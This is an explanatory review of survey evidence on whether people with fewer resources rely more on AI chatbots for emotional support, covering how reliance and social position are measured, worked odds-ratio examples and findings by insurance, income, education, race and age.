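# Socioeconomic gradients in reliance on AI for emotional support

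## What reliance on a chatbot means and how social position is measured

People now talk to chatbots about stress, quarrels, loneliness and sometimes suicide. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce fluent replies. Some people confide in general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Others use companion apps such as Replika or Character.AI, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Some clinicians and policy researchers suspect that people with little money, education, insurance or social standing rely on chatbots most and are harmed most by doing so.

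Socioeconomic status (SES) is a person's position in society, and a socioeconomic gradient is a steady rise or fall in some outcome as SES increases. To find a gradient in reliance on chatbots, a researcher has to measure both reliance and SES, and neither is straightforward to measure.

### Use, reliance and dependence

Emotional-support use is any use of a chatbot, even once, to handle stress, feelings, loneliness or mental health concerns. Surveys mostly count this kind of use. In *From Chatbots to Confidants*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries and sorted them with a single question about whether they had used an AI chatbot for emotional support. Among those who said yes, 34.0% were occasional users, 31.5% used one at least weekly, and 44.9% gave curiosity as one of their reasons. The question therefore groups people who tried a chatbot once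 out of curiosity with people who confide in one every night.

Emotional reliance means regular use of a chatbot as a main source of emotional support, whether or not it does any harm. Emotional dependence is reliance that the person finds hard to stop and that causes distress or crowds out other parts of life.

It is hard to say where reliance turns into dependence. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) note that research on decision aids has a fairly clear threshold, which is that people rely too much when they accept a wrong answer. Comfort has no wrong answer of that kind, and limiting the amount would require someone to decide how much is too much. They therefore define overreliance by the character of the use, as use that is compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing (the user hands important judgments over to the machine). In 114 conversations donated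 by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, they found at least one such behaviour in 63.2%, but visible harm in only 10.5%. Transcripts miss harm that happens away from the screen, but the gap is wide enough that the behaviours should not themselves be counted as harm.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) similarly focuses on exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI calls this "emotional reliance", though it is much closer to dependence as defined above. The company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. The gap between 63.2% and 0.15% mostly reflects what each figure counts, rather than how harmful the products are. The higher figure counts whole conversations on companion apps and covers a broad list of behaviours, while the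 lower one is a share of everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week, including for homework or recipes.

Time spent with a chatbot is a poor measure of reliance on it. *Always Want to Use it for Everything (2026)* found that young adults' own sense of being dependent did not match time-based measures. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* likewise notes that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, a bit of extra reassurance, or the chatbot having a central role in how a person manages their feelings.

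Psychologists have therefore built questionnaires. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a 20-item scale for Chinese college students that covers loss of control, withdrawal symptoms, use to change one's mood, and damage to the rest of life. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* uses an eight-item scale with no clinical cut-off. On a scale without a cut-off, a "more dependent" group is one with a higher average score, and it may not include anyone a doctor would treat.

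### Two people who chat for the same forty minutes

In a hypothetical example, a warehouse worker comes off the night shift and talks to a chatbot for forty minutes about dreading the next one. The worker can't afford a therapist, and the few friends who might listen are asleep. A salaried analyst also talks to the chatbot for forty minutes about dreading the next workday, but sees a therapist every other week and has a partner and two old friends to call.

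Both count as emotional-support users, and their logged minutes would not distinguish them. Only the worker is emotionally reliant, because the chatbot is a main source of support for the worker but not for the other person. Based on these facts, neither is dependent.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate conversations from 1.5 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude on several scales, including "reliance and dependency", which ran from none to severe. They instructed the model not to infer dependence from long conversations, frequent visits or intimate disclosures, and to focus on the question "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" If the user functions normally without it, the rating is "none", however heavy the use.

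During the outage, the analyst calls a friend, while the worker sleeps badly and has nobody to tell. The outage test treats the worker's distress as evidence of dependence, and the instructions similarly lower the rating for a user who keeps seeing a therapist and friends. This is sensible for judging one person's risk, but it causes trouble when comparing social groups, because the worker's distress may only reflect a lack of alternatives. A better test of dependence would be to give the worker access to an affordable therapist and see whether the nightly chats become less frequent.

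A scale that adds points for having nobody else to turn to will give higher scores to low-resource groups (people short of money, insurance, education, available care or social support) even when they are no more dependent on the chatbot. People with resources can also become dependent. One of the "severe" examples that Sharma and colleagues wrote for their rater is a user with depression who has a therapist, finds monthly sessions "not the same", and felt panicked and lost during an outage.

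### Four ways to place a person in society

Income is the most direct measure of material resources, and people pay for therapy out of it. Researchers usually ask about household income and should adjust it for the number of people it supports. Income can change within a month, and some respondents decline to state it. It also understates the social position of some younger and older adults, such as a medical student or a pensioner with a paid-off house, who may report very little income.

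Education is easier to ask about. It reflects knowledge and, in part, the family a person grew up in, and it rarely changes after early adulthood. It does not measure the quality of schooling, and it means different things in different generations. Because older people left school earlier on average, comparing less and more educated adults partly means comparing old and young. This complicates studies of chatbot use because age separated users from non-users more sharply than any other trait in the seven-country survey.

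Health insurance status measures access to care more than social position. In the United States, it can determine whether someone can afford therapy, though having insurance does not guarantee that a nearby therapist will accept it. In countries where a public system covers everyone, insurance status differs little between people.

The MacArthur Scale of Subjective Social Status, or MacArthur ladder, measures where people think they stand in society. Respondents see a drawing of a ladder with ten rungs and mark the one where they place themselves. At the top are the people with the most money, the most education and the best jobs, and at the bottom are those with the least money and education and the worst jobs or none. Amat-Lefort and colleagues chose it because perceived standing is easier to compare across countries than income. The ladder also tracks health well, and in a 29-country comparison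 it was more closely associated with health than objective measures of status were.

It is less clear what a rung stands for. In *What Does the MacArthur Scale of Subjective Social Status Measure?*, Galvan, Payne and colleagues (2023) report three studies with 1,310 American adults. They found that people's answers reflected both their economic circumstances and, separately, their standing, meaning their power, control and influence in their community, so a high rung might reflect a good salary or a respected place in a congregation.

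Where people place themselves on a ladder of social status also depends on whom they compare themselves with. Moss, Kelly and colleagues (2023), in *Examining individual social status using the MacArthur Scale of Subjective Social Status*, studied pregnant women in three wards of Bradford, in northern England, that rank among the most deprived tenth of the country. Of the women who answered, 23% put themselves on the top three rungs compared with their neighbours, and 13% did so compared with England as a whole. Moss, Kelly and colleagues (2023), in *Turning their backs on the ‘ladder of success’?*, report that 17.3% gave no answer on the England ladder, although only 2.8% had skipped a question shortly before it about how they were managing financially. If the people who decline are mostly those who feel low in the order, the data underrepresent people on the lowest rungs.

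If the warehouse worker had trained as a nurse abroad, they would rank low by income, high by education, at the bottom by insurance, and perhaps on the sixth rung of a social ladder when comparing themselves with their neighbours. Four surveys, each using one of these measures, could correctly place the same worker in four different social positions.

### Reading a gradient

Most studies report differences between groups as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. An adjusted odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, with other measured differences held constant. A value of 1 means the odds are equal after adjustment. In the invented survey below, the outcome is emotional-support use.

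| | Uninsured | Insured |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| 40 and over | 10 of 100 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Everyone | 90 of 300 (30%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |

The odds of using a chatbot are 90 to 210, or 0.43, for the uninsured and 60 to 240, or 0.25, for the insured, so the unadjusted odds ratio is about 1.7. The uninsured are 1.5 times as likely to use a chatbot (30% against 20%), and the gap between this ratio and the odds ratio widens as an outcome gets more common. Within each age band, the insured and the uninsured use chatbots at the same rate, so the odds ratio adjusted for age is exactly 1. The whole difference arises because the uninsured in this survey are younger.

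Both numbers are correct. The raw 30% and 20% are enough for someone planning safeguards, who needs to know who uses chatbots, but studying whether lack of insurance leads people to use them requires the adjusted figure.

A gradient also requires more than two groups. If use fell from 30% to 25% to 20% to 15% across four income bands, that would be a gradient. In the seven-country survey, favourable views of chatbot support did not rise steadily with each rung and stood out only among people above the seventh rung, so the survey shows a difference between the top and everyone else rather than a gradient.

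### Distress and the inverse care law

Poorer people had worse health and more distress, on average, long before chatbots existed. According to social causation theory, which *Radically reframing studies on neurobiology and socioeconomic circumstances* summarises, scarcity and chronic stress raise the risk of depression, anxiety disorders and post-traumatic stress disorder. Illness can also make people lose jobs or miss schooling, so some of the association comes from illness worsening people's circumstances. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* concludes that, for health in general, the weight of evidence favours the view that circumstances cause illness.

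In *The inverse care law*, Tudor Hart (1971), a general practitioner in a Welsh mining village, wrote that the supply of good care tends to "vary inversely with the need for it". Doctors and politicians were still quoting the phrase more than 45 years later (Warren, 2018, *Julian Tudor Hart*). They less often quote his further claim that the law operates more completely where medicine is more exposed to market forces. Chatbots are commercial products, and the law concerns good care, so a free chatbot available at any hour would be an exception only if the support it gave was good.

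### The claim in parts

Refoua, Gigi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* that the risks of general-purpose chatbots fall disproportionately on vulnerable people, including those who can't get professional care because of cost or distance. They warn that the result may be a "two-tier" system, with human therapists for the privileged and automated companionship for everyone else. This is plausible, but their list of vulnerable people also includes adolescents, trauma survivors, and people who are isolated or have severe symptoms. The studies they cite for the list concern symptoms, attachment, isolation and trauma, not income or insurance. Although distress and poverty overlap, evidence about distressed people doesn't establish that poorer people face greater risk.

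Public health has a standard way to take such a claim apart. Gauffin (2026), in *Who is worthy of protection?*, reviews a model by the epidemiologist Finn Diderichsen and colleagues, in which health inequality grows out of unequal exposure to a hazard, unequal vulnerability to it, and unequal consequences once a person is ill, the last depending on things like insurance, type of job and social networks. Carried over to chatbots, with products and benefits added, it gives five premises:

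1. Low-resource groups use chatbots more for emotional support. (This is exposure.)
2. The same amount and kind of use does them more harm. (This is susceptibility.)
3. They get riskier products, such as ones whose makers practise engagement optimisation, designing or training for time spent and return visits, or ones that manipulate, working on a user's loneliness or guilt instead of giving reasons.
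4. They have less other help when something goes wrong.
5. The benefits they get do not outweigh all this.

The first four multiply. Every number in the next table is invented.

| | Low-resource group | Better-off group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 10,000 | 10,000 | |
| Use a chatbot for support | 30%: 3,000 | 20%: 2,000 | 1.5 |
| Become dependent, given the same product | 3%: 90 | 2%: 40 | 1.5 |
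| Cases after allowing for riskier products | 20% more: 108 | no change: 40 | 1.2 |
| Come to lasting harm for want of other help | 50%: 54 | 25%: 10 | 2.0 |

No single ratio is above 2, yet the low-resource group has 5.4 times as many people harmed. This is why *Conceptualizing the Mechanisms of Social Determinants of Health* holds that exposure or susceptibility alone only partly explains unequal health. It is also why a survey of who uses chatbots cannot show which group suffers more harm. If the rates of use were swapped, to 30% of the better-off group and 20% of the low-resource group, the low-resource group would still have 36 cases of harm to the better-off group's 15.

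The social gradient in exposure can also reverse. Gauffin notes that some early studies of COVID-19 found that people of higher social position were exposed sooner, and that Swedish news reports attributed part of the early middle-class infections to Alpine travellers. Income differences in severe illness were fairly small in the first wave and widened considerably in the second. Use of a new technology that starts among educated and well-off people could follow the same pattern, though this is not certain.

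The warehouse worker's case illustrates a weakness in this calculation. If researchers measure dependence with a scale that treats having nobody else as a symptom, they count the lack of other help twice, once as susceptibility and again as a consequence. If this double counting explained the entire susceptibility gap in the table, the true ratio would be 3.6.

Benefits have to be weighed against the harm, so they don't belong in the multiplication. They may well be largest in the same group. Losing the chatbot would inconvenience the analyst, but it would leave the worker with no one to talk to at that hour. If the chats cause lasting harm to 54 of the 3,000 low-resource users and help 300 others get through a bad winter, that group has the most harm and, quite possibly, the most help. Comparing the number of people harmed and helped can't settle which matters more, because no number of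 easier evenings makes up for a death.

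## What surveys of adults find about income, education and insurance

The first of the five premises is that low-resource groups use chatbots more for emotional support. It is the easiest to check, because researchers can ask people directly. Several research groups have surveyed adults since late 2025, and their results conflict. Their overall percentages are not comparable, because the surveys asked about different things, from any use of AI for mental health information to weekly talks about personal worries.

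### More use among the uninsured

The clearest evidence of a socioeconomic gradient comes from a survey by KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation. Between 24 February and 2 March 2026, KFF asked 1,343 US adults whether they had used an AI tool or chatbot in the past year for information or advice about their mental health or emotional wellbeing, and 16% said they had. The figure was 30% among adults without health insurance and 14% among those with it.

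The sample suits this purpose well. About three quarters of it came from a panel that recruits members at random by post and phone. Surveys that rely on volunteers from online panels are more likely to miss people who are poor or seldom online. KFF added 324 people with prepaid mobile phones, mainly to reach more Hispanic and Black adults, and interviewed in Spanish as well as English. It weighted the answers to match the adult population by age, education, race and internet use, among other things, but not by income or insurance.

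The insurance gap seems specific to mental health. About 29% of adults had used AI for questions about their physical health, and that share did not differ by insurance status. If uninsured adults were simply more inclined to use AI, they would presumably have used it more for physical health too.

The size of the gap is less certain because few respondents were uninsured. KFF does not list their number, but the percentages (30% of uninsured adults, 14% of insured adults and 16% overall) imply roughly one respondent in eight, or fewer than 200 people. The margin of error for a group that size is about nine points, so the true share among the uninsured could be anywhere from about 20% to about 40%, still above the 14% among insured adults.

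Age probably explains some of the gap between uninsured and insured adults, but not all of it. Younger adults are more likely to be uninsured, and 28% of adults under 30 had used AI for mental health advice, against 18% of those aged 30 to 49 and 8% of those aged 50 and over. If a third of the uninsured were under 30, half were aged 30 to 49 and the rest were older, and each group used AI at the rate typical of its age, about 20% of the uninsured would have used it for mental health advice. That is higher than the rate among the insured but well below the 30% found among the uninsured. The conclusion is uncertain because 20% is close to the bottom of the margin of error for that 30%, and KFF published no figures adjusted for age.

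The question also covered a broad range of uses. Among adults, 11% said they had used AI to look up symptoms or general information about a mental health condition, 11% to seek advice or coping skills, and 9% to talk through personal concerns as they might with a companion. Only the last is clearly the kind of confiding that worries clinicians. KFF did not split these uses by insurance, so the uninsured may be confiding in chatbots more, looking up symptoms more, or both. KFF also did not publish use by income, and it reported income differences only in people's reasons for turning to AI.

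### Little difference by income or education

A finding about insurance may not hold for income. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025, asking how many days in a typical week they used generative AI or chatbots to discuss or deal with mental health concerns. Of the respondents, 35.3% did so on at least one day, and two thirds of those on only one or two days.

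The researchers also classed 99 people, 5.5% of the sample, as heavy users. These people used AI this way every day, or on five or six days a week for at least half an hour, or on three or four days a week for at least an hour.

The next table gives the adjusted odds ratios related to resources. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true values reasonably compatible with the data. If an interval includes 1, the survey does not show a clear difference between the two groups.

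| Comparison | Any weekly use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $40,000 v. $125,000 and over | 1.01 (0.70–1.45) | 0.73 (0.34–1.55) |
| Income $40,000–74,000 v. $125,000 and over | 1.24 (0.89–1.72) | 0.80 (0.41–1.56) |
| Income $75,000–124,000 v. $125,000 and over | 0.96 (0.68–1.37) | 1.11 (0.56–2.21) |
| No college degree v. degree | 1.16 (0.92–1.46) | 1.19 (0.74–1.90) |
| Not in the labour force v. in it | 0.50 (0.38–0.65) | 0.45 (0.24–0.84) |
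| No friend to confide in v. at least one | 0.80 (0.59–1.07) | 1.12 (0.64–1.97) |

The best estimate is that the poorest and richest groups are equally likely to use a chatbot this way each week, and use does not rise or fall steadily with income across the brackets in between. The interval is also consistent with a moderate difference. If 35% of the richest group did so, the share in the poorest group could be between about 27% and 44%.

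The estimates for heavy use are much less certain because they rest on 99 people spread over four income brackets. If 5.5% of the richest group were heavy users, the share in the poorest could be anywhere from 2% to 8%. The survey is decent evidence against a large income gradient in weekly use among adults under 50. It is only weak evidence for or against a gradient in heavy use, which is closer to emotional reliance.

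In estimating the income rows, Ueda and colleagues held constant symptoms of depression and anxiety, suicidal thoughts and past counselling, as well as age, race and the other traits in the table. People with such symptoms had 1.7 times the odds of weekly use. If low income makes people distressed, and distress leads them to use a chatbot, the extra use is counted under distress rather than income.

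Ueda and colleagues report no consistent pattern by employment, but in their table people outside the labour force have half the odds of weekly use, with an interval well away from 1. The estimate for heavy use is similar, though less certain. They define this group to include the unemployed, students, homemakers, the retired and anyone who declined to answer, so it is not a measure of poverty. Even so, this is the largest difference by social position in the table, and it runs against the premise that worse-off people rely more on AI for emotional support. Having nobody to confide in made no clear difference to use.

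These results may not apply to the whole country. The respondents belonged to a commercial online panel that pays its members to take surveys. Although the researchers set quotas for sex, age, race and ethnicity, they warn against treating the sample as nationally representative. The share who used AI weekly (35%) is well above the share of under-50s who told KFF they had used it even once in a year. People who earn money from online surveys are probably comfortable with software whatever their income, so a sample of them could hide an income difference that exists elsewhere.

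Education makes only a small difference in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a poll by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina. In May 2026, the polling firm YouGov screened about 4,000 adult internet users for the center to find those who had used an AI language model in the past six months for at least one of seven social or emotional purposes. The center calls these people "AI companion users" and estimates that they make up 27% of online adults.

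That label is broad, since one of its seven purposes is entertaining oneself, which 66% of the group had done. Only 32% had discussed their feelings with AI, and 20% had used it when lonely. Few used companion apps, with 8% having used Character.AI compared with 83% for ChatGPT. The people who had discussed their feelings make up about 9% of online adults, the same as KFF's figure for people who talked through personal concerns.

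The share of companion users rose slightly with education, from 25% among people with a high school education or less to 26% among those with some college, 30% among those with a four-year degree and 32% among those with a postgraduate degree. The difference by age was much larger, with companion users making up 36% to 38% of adults under 50 and 14% to 17% of older adults. The center did not publish separate education figures for people who had discussed their feelings, so entertainment use could account for the whole increase with education.

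Daily use rises more clearly with education and income. Among the companion users, 44% of those with a four-year degree used a chatbot every day, against 32% of those without one. The share was 28% for household incomes below $50,000, 41% from $50,000 to $100,000, and 44% above that. Together, the two sets of education figures imply that about 8% of online adults without a degree, and 13% or 14% of graduates, used AI for one of the seven purposes and also used a chatbot daily.

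The question about daily use covered every purpose, including work, so an office worker who drafts emails with ChatGPT every morning and once asked it about a quarrel with a sister would count as a daily companion user. Better-off people in this poll use chatbots more, but this does not establish that they use them more for comfort.

### More use on the higher rungs

The strongest result in the opposite direction comes from a seven-country survey that Amat-Lefort and colleagues conducted in November 2025 using the MacArthur ladder. They published the number of users and non-users on each rung. The results below combine the rungs into groups.

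| Rung on the ladder | Respondents | Users | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 (worst off) | 458 | 76 | 17% |
| 4–7 | 3,244 | 841 | 26% |
| 8–10 (best off) | 939 | 426 | 45% |

The share of users rises from 14% on the bottom rung to 59% on the ninth, with a dip at the fifth, then falls to 46% on the tenth. Use therefore rises more evenly than users' opinions of chatbot support, which stand out mainly at the top. Use rises even more steeply with education, from 9% of people who had only finished primary school to 19% of those with a high school education, 40% of those with a bachelor's degree and 57% of those with a doctorate. Germany was an exception, with high school graduates more common among users than among non-users.

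None of these percentages measures prevalence, the share of the whole population that uses chatbots this way. The team aimed for 200 people per country, and the sample included between 184 and 200 users in each of the seven countries. The number of non-users ranged from 128 in the United Kingdom to 750 in France. Apparently the panel company kept recruiting until it had roughly 200 users in each country, and the non-users were the other people it recruited in the process.

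The published national rates, from 20% in France to 59% in the United Kingdom, depend on who was surveyed. In the British sample, 140 of the 312 respondents were aged 25 to 34, the age group most likely to use chatbots for support. A poll designed to represent the UK found a lower rate at almost the same time. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that 37% of 2,000 UK adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Censuswide conducted that poll between 27 October and 3 November 2025. The American figure of 31.5% from the seven-country survey is likewise about twice what KFF found a few months later.

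The comparison between rungs is more reliable than the national rates. If the panel company had recruited twice as many non-users on every rung, the share of users would have been 9% instead of 17% on the bottom three rungs, and 29% instead of 45% on the top three. The odds ratio would have stayed the same. The odds of being a user are 426 to 513 at the top and 76 to 382 at the bottom, a ratio of about 4.2, and doubling the non-users in both groups halves both odds. Medical researchers rely on the same property when they recruit a fixed number of patients and compare them with healthy people. It holds only if the panel's non-users are typical of non-users on their rung, and nobody can be sure of that in a volunteer panel.

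A bigger weakness is that Amat-Lefort and colleagues compared users with non-users one trait at a time, without holding age constant. In this sample, 63% of people aged 25 to 34 were users, compared with only 7% of those aged 65 and over. The researchers also pooled countries whose samples differed in age, status and share of users. They report that the British sample had the highest share of users, that its members were also young and ranked themselves high in status, and that it had the largest age and status differences between users and non-users. These age and country differences must explain some of the difference in use between the status rungs, but the published figures don't show how much.

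The team did adjust its analysis of users' views of chatbots for age, education, religion, marital status and gender, and allowed for differences between countries. Social status was still the strongest predictor of favourable views. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.60 on the fifth rung of the status ladder, 3.69 on the seventh, 3.85 on the eighth, 4.15 on the ninth and 4.32 on the tenth. Perceived benefit barely changed between the third rung (3.90) and the eighth (3.97), but rose to 4.28 on the ninth and 4.36 on the tenth.

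After adjustment, users on the lowest three rungs of the ladder saw as much benefit in chatbots as those on the seventh, though they trusted chatbots somewhat less. Only 76 users were on the lowest three rungs, so the estimate is rough.

A third scale, which Amat-Lefort and colleagues call usage intention, comes closer to measuring emotional reliance than anything else in these surveys, though it mixes attitudes with habits. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as that they used the chatbot frequently for support, that it was a regular part of their routine, and that it was usually one of the first places they turned. Average agreement was 3.54 among those who placed themselves on the fifth rung and 4.39 among those on the tenth. Taken at face value, this means that among people who use chatbots for support, those who rank themselves highest rely on them most.

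Some respondents may tick the highest option on any scale, which would make them appear both very high in status and very fond of chatbots. A possible sign of this is that more people placed themselves on the tenth rung (189) than on the ninth (170), although one would expect the numbers to shrink towards the top of the ladder. The team removed people who gave the same answer throughout or failed attention checks, and it acknowledges that a habit of agreeing could have affected the ratings. Always picking the top option cannot easily explain why ratings are also high on the ninth rung, since those respondents would have chosen the tenth.

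The four surveys can be compared on one scale by dividing the odds for the group with fewer resources by the odds for the group with more.

| Survey | Fewer resources v. more | Odds ratio | Adjusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | Uninsured v. insured | 2.6 | No |
| Ueda and colleagues | Income under $40,000 v. $125,000 and over | 1.0 | Yes |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | High school or less v. postgraduate degree | 0.7 | No |
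| Amat-Lefort and colleagues | Rungs 1–3 v. rungs 8–10 | 0.24 | No |

Quoting only the first row or only the last would give quite different accounts of who confides in chatbots. The only adjusted figure is the closest to no difference, but it comes from a single volunteer sample of adults under 50, which is too little evidence to generalize to everyone.

### Racial gaps that income does not explain

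The American surveys agree much more closely on race. KFF found that 21% of Black adults and 19% of Hispanic adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 12% of White adults. The Imagining the Digital Future Center counted 31% of Black, 29% of Hispanic and 24% of White internet users as companion users.

The largest of the American surveys shows the same pattern. For *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, using a panel it recruits at random from postal addresses. Among chatbot users, 20% said they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, which is 10% of all adults. In response to a separate question, 4% of all adults said they used them for companionship.

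Pew Research Center's *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (2026) breaks these answers down by group. The last column below is the second divided by the first, which approximates the share of each group's chatbot users who seek emotional support.

| | Use chatbots at all | Use them for emotional support or advice | Use them for companionship | Emotional support, as a share of chatbot users |
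|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 46% | 7% | 2% | 15% |
| Hispanic | 49% | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| Black | 49% | 15% | 5% | 31% |
| Asian | 70% | 17% | 9% | 24% |

The 13%, 15% and 17% are too close to rank, because the margins of error for the smaller groups are four to six points. The rate for White adults is lower than all three. Black and White adults use chatbots at nearly the same rate, so the difference between them comes almost entirely from what they use chatbots for. The survey covers only English-speaking Asian adults, and their high overall rate of chatbot use accounts for a good part of their difference from White adults.

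The adjusted figures do not support an income explanation for these gaps, even though Black and Hispanic Americans have lower incomes on average and Hispanic adults are more often uninsured. With income, education, employment and symptoms held constant, Black respondents in the survey by Ueda and colleagues had 2.1 times the odds of weekly use that White respondents had (1.5 to 2.8), and 2.8 times the odds of heavy use (1.6 to 4.7). Hispanic respondents had 1.4 times the odds of weekly use (1.1 to 1.8), with no clear difference in heavy use. An income explanation fits Asian Americans even less well, because their median household income is the highest of the four groups.

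Pew Research Center states that the differences it describes in its text persist when it accounts for gender, age, income and education. Its figures on emotional support appear only in a chart, so it is unclear whether this check covered them.

Ueda and colleagues suggest that stigma, limited access to care and mistrust of conventional services may make AI more attractive to some minority groups, but they did not measure any of these. If access is the reason, the racial difference reflects a shortage of resources that household income doesn't capture, and the finding would support a version of the premise after all. If mistrust is the reason, the difference may not reflect a shortage of resources, since well-paid and well-insured people could also mistrust these services.

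### Surveys that leave resources out

Some recent surveys measure the use of AI for emotional support but don't report how it varies with resources. The British poll for Mental Health UK, for example, gives figures by age, from 64% at ages 25 to 34 down to 15% at 55 and over, and by sex (42% of men and 33% of women), but not by income or social class. British figures by income would be useful because the National Health Service treats people free of charge, so an income gradient there could not simply reflect who has insurance.

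*AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, which Gawel (2026) attributes to Dorit Hadar Shoval in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, examined distress in a survey of 584 people who already used generative AI. Of these, 29.3% had turned to it for emotional support. Because all the respondents were users, the comparable Pew figure is the 20% of chatbot users, not the 10% of all adults. According to Avi Blizovsky's Hebrew-language news report (2026), the study took place in Israel, and the share was 47% among respondents in severe distress.

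The researchers examined whether psychological distress and attachment style were associated with this kind of use. The result on distress supports the first premise only if distressed people who are poor turn to chatbots as readily as those who are better off. Those who are poor might be less likely to own a suitable phone, know about chatbots or think of asking one for help.

Using Pew's data, Gottfried and colleagues sort families into three income tiers, adjusted for household size and local prices: lower (below about $51,900), middle, and upper (above about $155,600). In the lower tier, 20% of adults had heard nothing about AI chatbots, compared with 4% in the upper. The share who used chatbots for any purpose was 41% in the lower tier, 49% in the middle and 66% in the upper. The appendix does not break down use for emotional support by income, and it has no breakdowns by education.

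Without the missing figure, it is unclear which income tier is more likely to seek emotional support from chatbots. If chatbot users in every tier sought it at the overall rate of 20%, about 8% of lower-income adults and 13% of upper-income adults would do so. The two tiers would be equal, at 10% of adults, if about 24% of lower-income chatbot users and 15% of upper-income ones sought support. A gap of that size is quite possible, since the gap between Black and White chatbot users is larger. Pew asked the same people both questions and knows their incomes, so it could calculate the figure without another survey.

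## What surveys of teenagers and young adults find about family background

Few teenagers earn a living or have finished their education, so researchers classify them by their family's socioeconomic position. Surveys that ask young people about hardships such as money trouble or going hungry find more use of AI for emotional support among those who are worse off. A national survey that compared young people by their parents' education found no clear difference, and few results are available by household income.

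### What each measure stands for

Parental education usually means the highest qualification that either parent holds. Like an adult's own education, it reflects knowledge as well as earning power, and it does not change when a parent loses a job.

Household income shows more directly what a family can afford, but many teenagers don't know what their parents earn, so surveys that reach teenagers through a parent get better income data than classroom surveys. Income doesn't account for debts or high rent, and it is hard to assign to a child who splits the week between two homes.

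Researchers in England often use free school meals as a measure of family income. Children whose families receive certain welfare benefits can claim the meals, and schools record who does, so nobody has to ask pupils about money. The measure divides pupils into only two groups, so it can separate the poorest from everyone else but can't show a gradient. Families that earn slightly too much to qualify, or that qualify but never apply, are counted in the better-off group.

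Financial strain means difficulty paying bills or affording basic needs. It reflects debts and rent, which income does not, but a teenager's answer depends partly on how much their parents have told them. An unhappy teenager may also be more pessimistic about the family's finances, which could make strain and a need for comfort appear more closely related than they are. Food insecurity, or not reliably having enough to eat, is a severe form of strain that young people can report from their own experience.

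### Parents' education and household income

*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) provides the first national estimate for young Americans and includes parental education. In February and March 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 from two panels that recruit households at random. Of these, 13.1% had turned to generative AI for advice or help at times when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Among those aged 18 to 21, the share was 22.2%.

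The researchers adjusted for age, sex, race, region, parents' marital status and parents' highest level of education. They found no statistically significant difference by parents' education, but the article does not give the odds ratio. They did not test household income.

A sample of this size could easily miss a moderate difference. It included 440 people with a parent who had a degree and 304 whose parents had no more than a high school education. A gap between those groups would have to be about five percentage points to be statistically significant, and probably more after accounting for the survey weights. If 11% of one group and 15% of the other had used AI this way, the survey would probably not have detected the difference.

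The same research group ran a second survey in November 2025, with 1,009 people in the same age range. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that this time 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. The question had changed a little: it now covered feeling stressed as well as sad, angry or nervous, and its examples of chatbots included Character.AI.

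All of the increase came from people who sought advice less than once a month. The share of users who sought advice at least monthly fell from 65.5% in the first survey to 42.8% in the second. These users made up 8.6% of all young people in the first survey and 8.2% in the second. The broader question may have brought in more casual users, but the figures show no growth in regular use during those months.

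The next table gives the adjusted odds ratios from the second survey, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column compares only people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice.

| Comparison | Ever asked | Asks at least monthly, among users |
|---|---|---|
| Female v. male | 2.10 (1.36–3.23) | 1.16 (0.53–2.58) |
| Aged 15–17 v. 12–14 | 2.84 (1.53–5.28) | 2.45 (0.65–9.27) |
| Aged 18–21 v. 12–14 | 3.65 (1.98–6.74) | 2.32 (0.59–9.08) |
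| Black v. White | 0.79 (0.40–1.55) | 5.45 (1.44–20.66) |
| Hispanic v. White | 1.27 (0.75–2.15) | 2.20 (0.93–5.20) |
| Other v. White | 2.50 (1.22–5.13) | 1.83 (0.53–6.29) |
| Metropolitan area v. elsewhere | 1.09 (0.57–2.08) | 2.42 (0.71–8.28) |
| Talked to a physician about mental health v. not | 1.89 (1.18–3.03) | 0.71 (0.29–1.72) |

This model does not include parental education or household income, so the larger of the two headline figures is not evidence about family background. Talking to a physician requires some access to care, but it is also more common among people in distress, so it can't be used as a measure of family resources.

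The high odds ratio for monthly use among Black respondents is based on only 16 Black users. McBain and colleagues suggest that Black youths may have less access to professionals or find them less responsive to their needs, and they call for further research because the group was so small.

Pew Research Center's survey of teenagers included more Black respondents and found racial differences in whether teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice at all. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, and one parent of each, conducted between 25 September and 9 October 2025. The share who had used a chatbot this way was 12% overall, 21% among Black teenagers, 13% among Hispanic teenagers and 8% among White teenagers.

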